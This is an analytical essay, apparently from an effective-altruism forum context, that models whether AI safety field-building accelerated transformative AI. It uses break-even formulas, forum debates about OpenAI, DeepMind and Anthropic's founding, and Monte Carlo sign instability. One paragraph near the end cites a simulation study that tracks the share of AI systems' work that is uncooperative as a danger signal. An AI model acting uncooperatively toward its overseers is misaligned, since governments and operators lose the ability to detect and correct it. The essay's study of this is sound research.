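| 50% a year | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 4.0 years |

The lowest growth rate is McAleese's for technical research. The highest is calculated from *Building the field of AI safety*, which says the number of people working full-time on AI risk grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. This calculation assumes that "a few dozen" means about 40. Faster growth lowers the threshold because the smaller field would have caught up sooner.

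The formula assumes that the smaller field would have kept growing at the same rate during its extra years. If field-building caused that growth, this assumption is too optimistic. With s at 0.5 and no growth in the extra years, the threshold rises from 2.8 to 4 years.

The threshold rises much more if the field grows only in response to AI progress, because slower progress would then have slowed the field's growth too. If field-building sped up AI evenly over twenty years, the threshold becomes 20 × s / (1 − s) years, or 5 years for s = 0.2 and 20 years for s = 0.5. Someone who credits ChatGPT with most of the recent interest in AI safety should therefore be less troubled by an early acceleration than someone who thinks the field would have grown anyway.

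### Serial research, laws and AI researchers

Diminishing returns don't change the formula for a field with a long history. If the field's yearly output is R^k, a larger field gains less from its extra people, but a smaller field also gains less from its later growth, and the two effects cancel. They cancel only partly in a field with a short history. If we count only twenty years of work, the threshold for s = 0.5 is 2.6 years when k is 0.5 and 1.8 years when k is 0.2.

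Serial research can lower the threshold much further. If alignment takes 25 consecutive years no matter how many people join, field-building helps only by getting the work started sooner. If it brought the start forward by two years, it could bring TAI forward by up to two years without doing harm. If the same people would have started at the same time anyway, any acceleration does harm.

One forum commenter doubted that alignment research can make serial progress independently of AI progress, and compared it to nuclear fusion safety research, which is inseparable from research on fusion itself. If the commenter is right, slower AI progress would also have delayed much of the serial work, and the threshold would fall less.

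Extra time is also useful for laws, security and other purposes, which lowers the threshold. If these uses make each extra year worth another 600 researcher-years, the threshold in the example with 2,000 researchers falls from 2.8 to 2.1 years. The harms of waiting, such as deaths that TAI might have prevented, raise it again.

AI systems that do alignment research don't change the threshold if they become available a fixed time before TAI, because a slower world would have had them for just as long. But if competition between companies also shortened this final period, the threshold falls. In the earlier example, AI systems did 2,400 researcher-years of work annually, and losing six months of that work lowers the threshold to 2.1 years. If safety-minded people inside the companies instead lengthened the period by six months, the threshold would rise to 3.3 years.

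### How much of the field depends on field-building

80,000 Hours credits deliberate recruiting with much of the field's growth, which suggests that s is large, but it gives no figure. Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey allows a rough calculation, since 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the funder supported among their main influences. If those influences were decisive for all of them, s would be 0.6, and field-building could have shortened timelines by 3.7 years before doing net harm. If they were decisive for only a third of them, s would be 0.2 and the limit would be less than a year.

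The survey probably makes field-building look more important than it was. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges that some respondents came through organisations that do such work, and that people may have thought of Coefficient Giving's grantees because Coefficient Giving was asking. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, so it provides little evidence about the earlier years when DeepMind and OpenAI began.

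On the other hand, the 60% figure leaves out influences that a broader definition of field-building would include, such as Yudkowsky's writing, which recruited people without being a funded programme. If field-building includes everyone who first argued that advanced AI might be dangerous, there might have been hardly any field without it. As s approaches 1, the threshold grows without limit, because no amount of extra time helps if there is no field to use it.

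Others might also have done some of the larger field's work without it. In the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a reader called Henry doubted that the safety movement had made much difference to interpretability, since companies had a commercial reason to study their own models. If he is right, s should be smaller than the share of people who owe their careers to field-building. But companies might have favoured research that improved their products over research on rare but catastrophic failures, in which case they would have done only part of the field's work.

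### Charging the companies to field-building

The largest disagreement is about a. In 2026, a commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* wrote that, loosely speaking, efforts to get people working on existential risk had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter thought these efforts had probably done far more harm than good if one counts the companies, but wasn't sure one should.

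*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes an earlier version of this charge. Its writer believed that alignment ideas and the communities around them played a substantial part in founding the same three companies, and so had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". The writer would have felt better about a world without any of the three, but was quite uncertain about this.

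Habryka replied to the 2026 commenter that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits the same way. Because people spent years working on AI risk before it was fashionable, they now have a public record of taking it seriously for altruistic reasons. Their community is also one of the few that others look to when working out what to do about AI. Habryka thought this might outweigh the acceleration from all three companies, but he still found it plausible that the total effect had been negative.

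The user abergal, who wrote the essay, agreed with much of this. She didn't think field-building had sped up AI enough to take away a lot of time for useful preparation. She thought that without field-building, the world would have faced the risks "more blindly" and with less time to prepare usefully, since fewer people would have known what to prepare for.

None of them gave a value for s or a. The table uses invented values to show what each position might look like in the model, with g set to 0.25.

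| Position | s | a | Break-even | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies charged to field-building, benefits counted narrowly | 0.5 | 4 years | 2.8 years | Harm |
| Companies left out | 0.5 | 2 months | 2.8 years | Benefit |
| Habryka's broad count of both | 0.9 | 4 years | 9.2 years | Benefit |
| The negative total he finds plausible | 0.9 | 10 years | 9.2 years | Harm |
| abergal's smaller acceleration | 0.8 | 1 year | 6.4 years | Benefit |

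Habryka is right that costs and benefits should be counted over the same scope. If a conversation about the dangers of AI led one listener to start a company and another to start a safety team, a fair account includes both. But some of the benefits he lists also need to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. After ChatGPT, governments and journalists would probably have looked for experts on AI risk even without a long-standing community, and they might have found other people. Much of the value of a good public record also falls outside s, because such a record helps with laws and public understanding more than it adds research labour.

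abergal's argument depends on how small the field would have been. If s is 0.9, a world without field-building has a tenth of the researchers, and few people are ready to use its extra years. If s is 0.5, it has half of them. That world would hardly be blind, and after 2.8 more years it would have done as much research as the actual one.

Counting broadly also makes double counting easier. Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3 before he helped found Anthropic, so some of his influence could be counted under both companies. Even without early field-building, Google and other companies might have hired many of the same people and made some of the same advances later.

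Some benefits come from the companies themselves. Another commenter on the essay expected Anthropic's donors to provide much more money for AI safety very soon. Anyone who counts Anthropic's founding as a harm of field-building should also count that money as a benefit, along with the safety researchers Anthropic employs who would not otherwise have joined the field.

Some harms of field-building have nothing to do with timelines, and the model leaves them out. abergal mentions field-builders who misrepresent the main ideas to a wide audience, put off people who might have been sympathetic, or give power to people who go on to make the field worse. Her examples of serious harm include the actions of Bankman-Fried. She still judged the overall record very positive. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told her that such work had probably left the world in a much better position. Both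 are well placed to know the field, but abergal funds field-building and Shlegeris has hired people through it, so their judgements are not independent evidence.

### Is founding an AI company capabilities work?

A separate forum exchange in 2026 about how to measure the safety community's share of AI progress began with Christiano's 2021 argument that safety researchers are only a small part of the people advancing AI. One commenter applied this to Yudkowsky, who may have had an unusually large effect on timelines because he was talking about general AI in 2008, when few others took it seriously. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky's part in building the safety field more than made up for this effect, and asked what use extra time would be if few people were working on the problem.

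Someone replied that this argument was more convincing before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. These two companies account for a huge part of the last decade's progress, and safety researchers had close ties to both. Another reply was that helping to create such companies should count as capabilities work. On that definition, the safety community did a very significant share of the decade's capabilities work, and any estimate of side effects that leaves out the companies will be badly wrong.

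Let f be the community's share of ten years of AI progress, including the companies it helped to create. If nobody else would have done that work, the same progress would have taken 10 / (1 − f) years, so

a = 10 × f / (1 − f).

A 10% share gives an acceleration of 1.1 years, and a 50% share gives ten years. With g at 0.25, field-building breaks even at a share of 22% if s is 0.5, and at 39% if s is 0.8. "A very significant share" could easily be above or below these break-even shares. If others would have done half of the community's work anyway, the break-even shares double to 43% and 78%.

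Leaving the companies out is hard to justify when the aim is to judge early field-building as a whole. If a programme's graduates found a company because of what they learned there, the company's effect on AI progress is part of the programme's effect. But the safety community should get only part of the credit for what the companies did, because investors, chip makers and engineers with no interest in safety were also necessary, and most of them would otherwise have worked on something else in AI.

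Christiano's reasons for discounting side effects also apply less well to companies than to research. He thought that changing the world a great deal usually takes a lot of effort, so people rarely do it by accident. He made an exception for attempts to gain power or influence, where he expected different numbers. Someone who founds an AI company to influence how the technology develops is making such an attempt, and intends to advance AI as part of it.

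### The next recruit

The first commenter in the exchange accepted that the community had probably sped up AI more than its size suggested, and thought Barnes's objection to Christiano had aged well. Safety researchers had done only a small part of all capabilities work, but a much larger part of the work by people who believed general AI was coming, which is how they helped create companies that pursued it. Now that those companies and many other researchers share this belief, the commenter expected that someone persuaded by a friend to work on safety would speed up AI much less.

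A reply questioned whether the belief is so common. It argued that many researchers now talk about general AI because doing so has become socially acceptable, and that these researchers are worse at working out what comes next. It said that people who think independently about advanced AI can still speed it up by giving others a plan to follow. As an example, it suggested that Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and DeepMind from far behind partly because its staff take superintelligence and self-improving AI more seriously than most researchers elsewhere. It also claimed that Barnes was now underestimating how much METR contributes to acceleration.

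The two arguments can each be true of different recruits. As more money and people enter AI for commercial reasons, the average newcomer affects the pace of progress less, but an unusually original one may still affect it a great deal, especially at a small company that is about to choose its direction.

A verdict on past field-building therefore doesn't settle what to do now. Early field-building could have done harm by helping to create companies that would not otherwise have existed. Those companies now exist whether or not another student joins a safety course, so their founding is no longer part of *a*. Another forum commenter made the same point about the safety movement's future work, though they found it plausible that the movement as a whole had done more harm than good by starting the AI race earlier.

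Suppose early field-building brought TAI forward by four years with s at 0.5, so that it did harm overall. A compounding recruit to today's field of 600 would still add about 45 researcher-years, while an average capabilities researcher takes away only 0.24 a year. The next recruit would therefore almost certainly be a net gain.

Even if early field-building did far more good than harm, a new programme could still do harm by leading a few graduates to start a company that brings TAI forward by a month. The growing field would lose about 610 researcher-years, and replacing them would take 14 compounding recruits.

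The value of the next recruit also depends on how quickly newcomers become useful. One reader of abergal's essay expected AI systems that can do nearly all expert work around 2028, and thought perhaps half of the people who start on safety in the next year would always be worse researchers than AI. In reply to a similar worry about short timelines, abergal said that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter thought most of the benefit comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI, which depends less on being a better researcher than an AI system.

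Past mistakes can still help field-builders decide whom to recruit and where to send them. Habryka thought he could predict fairly well which kinds of programme would do good and which would do harm. His rough test was whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or to places that reward helping others understand the situation accurately. Under this test, a course whose graduates mostly join AI companies could fail even if it produces more safety researchers than one whose graduates advise governments.

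## How uncertain inputs change the sign

Each verdict on early field-building in the last section used one value for the share s and one for the acceleration a, but nobody knows either number. Someone who thinks that field-building brought TAI forward by about a year probably also gives some chance to a month and some to a decade. A *Monte Carlo simulation* draws a value for every input at random from a range that the user considers plausible, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often the action does good, how often it does harm, and its average effect.

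Forum writers often use Guesstimate, a free spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges instead of single numbers, or Squiggle, a small, free programming language for calculating with probability distributions. Both make the arithmetic easy, but the user still has to choose the ranges, and that choice can determine whether the result is a net benefit or a net harm. A model has *sign instability* if its result switches between the two when its inputs vary within plausible ranges.

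### A simulated balance

By the last section's measure of research labour, field-building did good if it brought the safety field forward by more years than it brought TAI forward. Suppose both shifts, in years, follow lognormal distributions, which suit guesses like "about three years, give or take a factor of two". For the safety field, the median is three years and the log standard deviation is 0.8, so about two-thirds of draws are within a factor of 2.2 of the median. For TAI, the median is one year and the log standard deviation is 1.2, so about two-thirds are within a factor of 3.3. These values are invented, and the results below are calculated exactly rather than simulated.

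Field-building does harm in about 22% of draws. On average, it brings the safety field forward by 4.1 years and TAI forward by 2.1, for a net gain of two years.

Now suppose someone has the same medians but is less sure about TAI, and uses a log standard deviation of 1.7.

| Distribution for the acceleration | Middle 90% of draws | Harmful draws | Average acceleration | Average net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
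| Log standard deviation 1.2 | 7 weeks to 7 years | 22% | 2.1 years | +2.1 years |
| Log standard deviation 1.7 | 3 weeks to 16 years | 28% | 4.2 years | −0.1 years |
| The same, capped at 100 years | 3 weeks to 16 years | 28% | 3.9 years | +0.2 years |
| The same, capped at 20 years | 3 weeks to 16 years | 28% | 3.0 years | +1.1 years |

The share of harmful draws rises only from 22% to 28%, but the average acceleration doubles and the net effect turns slightly negative. This person still thinks field-building probably did good but, going by the average, would have to oppose it.

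The average changes so much because draws from a lognormal distribution can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. With the wider range, half of the draws are under a year, and they contribute 4% of the average acceleration. The highest 5% of draws, all above 16 years, contribute 52%.

In about one in 300 of these draws, field-building brings TAI forward by more than a century, which few people would defend. Capping those draws at 100 years is enough to make the net effect positive again, though a cap can also be wrong if it excludes something that could really have happened. The sign here depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, which most users never think about when they enter a range.

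Rare draws also make the simulation unreliable. With the wider range and no cap, a run of 10,000 draws would give the wrong sign about 30% of the time, and it would take about 100,000 draws to reduce that to 3%.

So far the two inputs were drawn independently, but their independence is doubtful. If the early arguments about AI risk were very persuasive, they probably recruited more safety researchers and inspired more people to start AI companies. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two inputs, a large acceleration tends to come with a large gain for the safety field, so the share of harmful draws in the first case falls from 22% to 15%. With a correlation of −0.5, it rises to 26%. The averages stay the same because the model only subtracts one input from the other. In a model that multiplied two inputs with these spreads, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the average result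 by 62%.

### Projects that do nothing or backfire

In November 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities published a much larger simulation comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. For existential risk, each draw randomly sets whether the project works, does nothing or backfires, and whether a catastrophe happens anyway. In most draws the project makes no difference.

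The default settings give a small AI safety project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and one costing over $8 billion a 97.3% chance. If either project has an effect, the effect is good 70% of the time and bad 30%, and a backfire raises the risk 30% as much as a success lowers it. The large project therefore helps in 1.9% of draws and backfires in 0.8%. Backfires cancel only 13% of the expected benefit, and would have to be 2.3 times as large as successes to reverse the sign of the expected effect.

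When the model covers the far future, the average of 150,000 draws can be positive in one run and negative in the next. The value of preventing extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise last and how quickly it would spread through space. A few draws with enormous futures outweigh all the others, and the average is negative if the project backfires in one of them. Rethink Priorities found that the average stabilizes only after billions of draws.

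The model also draws every input independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity spreads fastest, their expected value could be hugely negative. Without such a correlation, a larger future can't change the sign, because it makes successes and backfires matter more in the same proportion. This would be true even if the default settings undervalued long-term projects by a factor of more than 10²⁰, as one reader thought.

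The settings have little evidence behind them. A reader discussing the model asked why the large AI project was more likely than the small one to do nothing, since they expected it to have a higher chance of both success and backfire. One of the developers agreed. Another said the team at Rethink Priorities had wanted to base the defaults on the best evidence and expert opinion but could not agree on them, and recommended putting "very little trust" in the published ones.

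### When the sign depends on attitudes to risk

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about the sign if they feel differently about doing harm. In Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy compared risky existential-risk projects with conservative ones. The risky projects have a larger expected effect but are less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire.

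She scored each by its order of magnitude per $1,000. A score of 5 means at least 100,000 units of benefit, and −5 means more than 100,000 units of harm. The table shows the scores under plain averaging and three other rules. Someone who follows the first of those three dislikes achieving nothing or doing harm, and would give up saving ten people for certain only if the chance of saving 1,000 were above 5%. Under plain averaging, a 1% chance is enough. Someone who follows either of the other two values any reduction in the probability of catastrophe, but gives extra weight to the least favourable estimates of its size.

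| Project | Plain average | Averse to failure and harm | Some extra weight on bad estimates | More extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years | 5 | −5 | 3 | −5 |
| Conservative, same period | 4 | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| Risky, effects last 100 to 1,000 years | 3 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Conservative, same period | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

The project with the highest average score is also among the worst under two of the other rules. Duffy based the 5% threshold on her own intuition and a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted at least a 5% chance. Even a 3% threshold would rule out all four projects.

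The first field-building example is less sensitive, because harm and benefit are closer in size and neither is rare. Averaged across all draws, the harmful ones lose 0.75 years and the beneficial ones gain 2.8. The total turns negative only if a year of harm is weighted more than about 3.8 times as heavily as a year of benefit.

### Corrections to two career models

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026), a forum post by a university student, estimates that one more early-career safety researcher does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell, which funds effective health charities. The student considered the inputs very conservative. One was a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, which the student attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group then pointed out that its published estimate was 25%.

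According to the post, its result scales with this probability, so the corrected figure would multiply the result by about 33. But no correction to the probability could make the result negative, because the model only multiplies positive numbers. One commenter thought the biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm. This commenter believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development.

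The student suggested giving the model a 90% chance that doubling the number of safety staff lowers the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. This would reduce the estimated benefit from 10% to 8%, and the chance of harm would have to reach 50% to change the sign. The commenter was not sure whether adjusting the model was the right response. They thought people should first be able to explain why safety work had done harm in the past and how they would avoid repeating it.

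An earlier model, Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022), received a different correction. It divided the field's total effect by the number of researchers, which gives a researcher's average effect instead of the marginal one. After a reader noticed this, Taylor added a factor that depends on how much worse the field would do at half its size. For example, if halving the field would lose 30% of its benefit, and each further researcher adds a constant fraction less than the one before, the next researcher adds 38% as much as the average researcher.

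This correction can't make a benefit negative by itself either, but it can make the net result negative in a model that also subtracts a cost. Suppose the average researcher's work is worth 1, and their side effects on AI progress cost 0.5. The average then implies that another researcher is a gain of 0.5, but if the next one's work is worth only 0.38, adding them is a loss of 0.12. The sign of a model's result changes most easily when the result is a small difference between two large, separately estimated numbers.

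### Wrong inputs and wrong models

A simulation covers uncertainty about its inputs, but not about how they combine. The first field-building example measured everything in years, so the same draws can give a different answer when the model measures research instead. Let b be the number of years by which field-building brought the safety field forward. Without field-building, total research by the time of TAI would have been

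e^(g(a − b))

times what it actually was. If each doubling of research is worth the same amount, then with g at 0.25, field-building gains three-quarters of a doubling on average. If each researcher-year is worth the same amount, the expected loss is infinite, because the average of this expression has no finite value when a is lognormal. A simulation would still produce a number, but it would jump upwards whenever a new extreme draw came along. The infinity appears because the model lets the field grow by 28% a year for however long the extra time lasts, which no field can do.

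One way to handle such doubts is to weight several models. Suppose someone gives 80% weight to the first example and 20% to the last section's serial model, in the case where any acceleration does harm. The chance of harm then rises from 22% to 38%, and the average net gain falls from 2.1 years to about 1.3. The serial model would need a weight of just over 50% to make the average negative.

Some possibilities require a model with a different structure. One forum argument is that partial success in safety research could raise the risk. If early AI systems fail in visible ways, research that fixes those failures makes the systems profitable, and companies will deploy them more widely. This is good if serious failures are larger versions of the visible ones, but if they are of a different kind, the research may lead companies to deploy systems they would otherwise have held back. A model in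 which research always lowers the risk can't produce this result, however wide its input ranges are.

Better data also won't fix mistakes in a model's structure. The problem with units that Trammell found in Cook and Corlouer's spending model could reverse the comparison between early and late spending even if every input were right. Rethink Priorities similarly notes that its own model's results will cover too narrow a range if the model leaves out important considerations.

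### No effect or net harm

In his 2021 Q&A, Christiano argued that people making a serious effort to do good should worry much more that their work won't matter than that it will do net harm. He thought people in effective altruism often made a "huge quantitative error" about this. In his view, if the harms they predicted were large enough to change the decision, the project usually had little chance of helping anyway.

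He also guessed that around half of all well-intentioned actions make the world worse in hindsight. These views are compatible because nearly any action has remote consequences that nobody could have foreseen, and these are as likely to be good as bad. They make the outcome uncertain without changing its expected value, so only predictable harms count against a project.

Rethink Priorities' default settings are consistent with his view of the probabilities, since they put the chance that the large AI project has no effect at 120 times the chance that it backfires. But if a higher chance of no effect reduces the expected benefits and harms by the same proportion, it shrinks the expected value without changing its sign. Raising that chance from 50% to 97.3% makes the expected value about 18 times smaller.

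The chance of success affects the sign if the harm happens whether or not the research succeeds. Suppose a project has some chance of producing work worth ten researcher-years, but is certain to bring TAI forward enough that the field loses one. It is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%. Below that, the project does net harm because it will probably have no effect on safety. Christiano made this exception for alignment work that hardly helps.

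Daniel Filan accepted that having no effect was a more important possibility than doing harm for people who think carefully about doing good. But he saw them putting much more effort into making sure they had an effect than into checking for harm. Christiano himself was sympathetic to extreme caution in biosecurity, where he thought it was easier to make things worse than better.

Others are more pessimistic about AI safety in particular. Holden Karnofsky has said that the odds of his actions turning out well are probably worse than 51 to 49, and that they get closer to even as one learns about more considerations. He still thinks AI safety is a great cause. One commenter on the student's career model thought a neutral outcome was very unlikely, because even worthless research takes attention away from better work, and exaggerated results make people too hopeful. *Assessment of AI safety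 agendas* proposes that anyone comparing research plans should consider how uncertain the sign of each one is, along with the usual criteria of scale, solvability and neglectedness.

These arguments justify looking for harms that models leave out. Most of the field-building calculations count only one harm, the acceleration of TAI, but safety work can also polarise politics, give companies undeserved credibility or concentrate power. The arguments don't show that the missing harms are larger than the missing benefits, such as better laws.

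The right level of caution also depends on whether the work can be stopped later. A forum writer argued that people should continue safety research while its value is uncertain, since stopping a research programme is much easier than starting one. A reader replied that stopping is often harder once people earn their living from the research, especially if outsiders can't easily judge it. The reader's point applies strongly to field-building, which deliberately creates careers and organisations.

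### What a simulation can still do

An unreliable average can still raise a useful question. In the field-building example, with medians of three years and one year, the net effect turns negative when the log standard deviation for TAI exceeds about 1.68. Hardly anyone has an opinion about that number, but it is equivalent to a 5% chance that early field-building brought TAI forward by at least 16 years. People who know the history of AI can argue about whether that chance is too high.

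A simulation can also show which input most needs better evidence. In the first version of the example, the acceleration accounts for 69% of the variance in the logarithm of the ratio between the two numbers. Learning that field-building had brought the safety field forward by exactly three years would lower the chance of harm only from 22% to 18%, while learning that it had brought TAI forward by exactly one year would lower it to about 8%. We would therefore probably learn more from historical research on the founding of the AI companies than from another survey of safety researchers.

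EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* also uses simulations to look for warning signs. It simulates many possible futures with different inputs and tracks the share of AI systems' work that is uncooperative, treating 10% as a somewhat arbitrary danger level. Observable misbehaviour often differs between the futures that stay below this level and those that exceed it, but the difference is often small, so a government that waited for a clear signal might not get one.

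Explicit models are perhaps most useful for locating disagreements. In May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched a fund that relies on a newer model, which scores charitable funds under eight attitudes to risk and includes the chance that grants do nothing or backfire. The organisation argues that people's unstated models are probably no better than explicit ones and are harder to criticise. A reader objected that the researchers' backgrounds could bias the many subjective choices such a model needs. Marcus Davis, who leads the organisation, accepted that nobody is unbiased and asked critics to point to particular inputs they thought were wrong.

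Disagreements are easier to locate if people write down what they expect before running the model. A reader of the 2023 model wished its developers had done this, because its results can seem obvious in hindsight. For field-building, each side could state a median and a 95th percentile for the acceleration before seeing the result. If their medians are close but their 95th percentiles are far apart, they mainly disagree about whether a few early conversations could have changed the date of TAI by decades.
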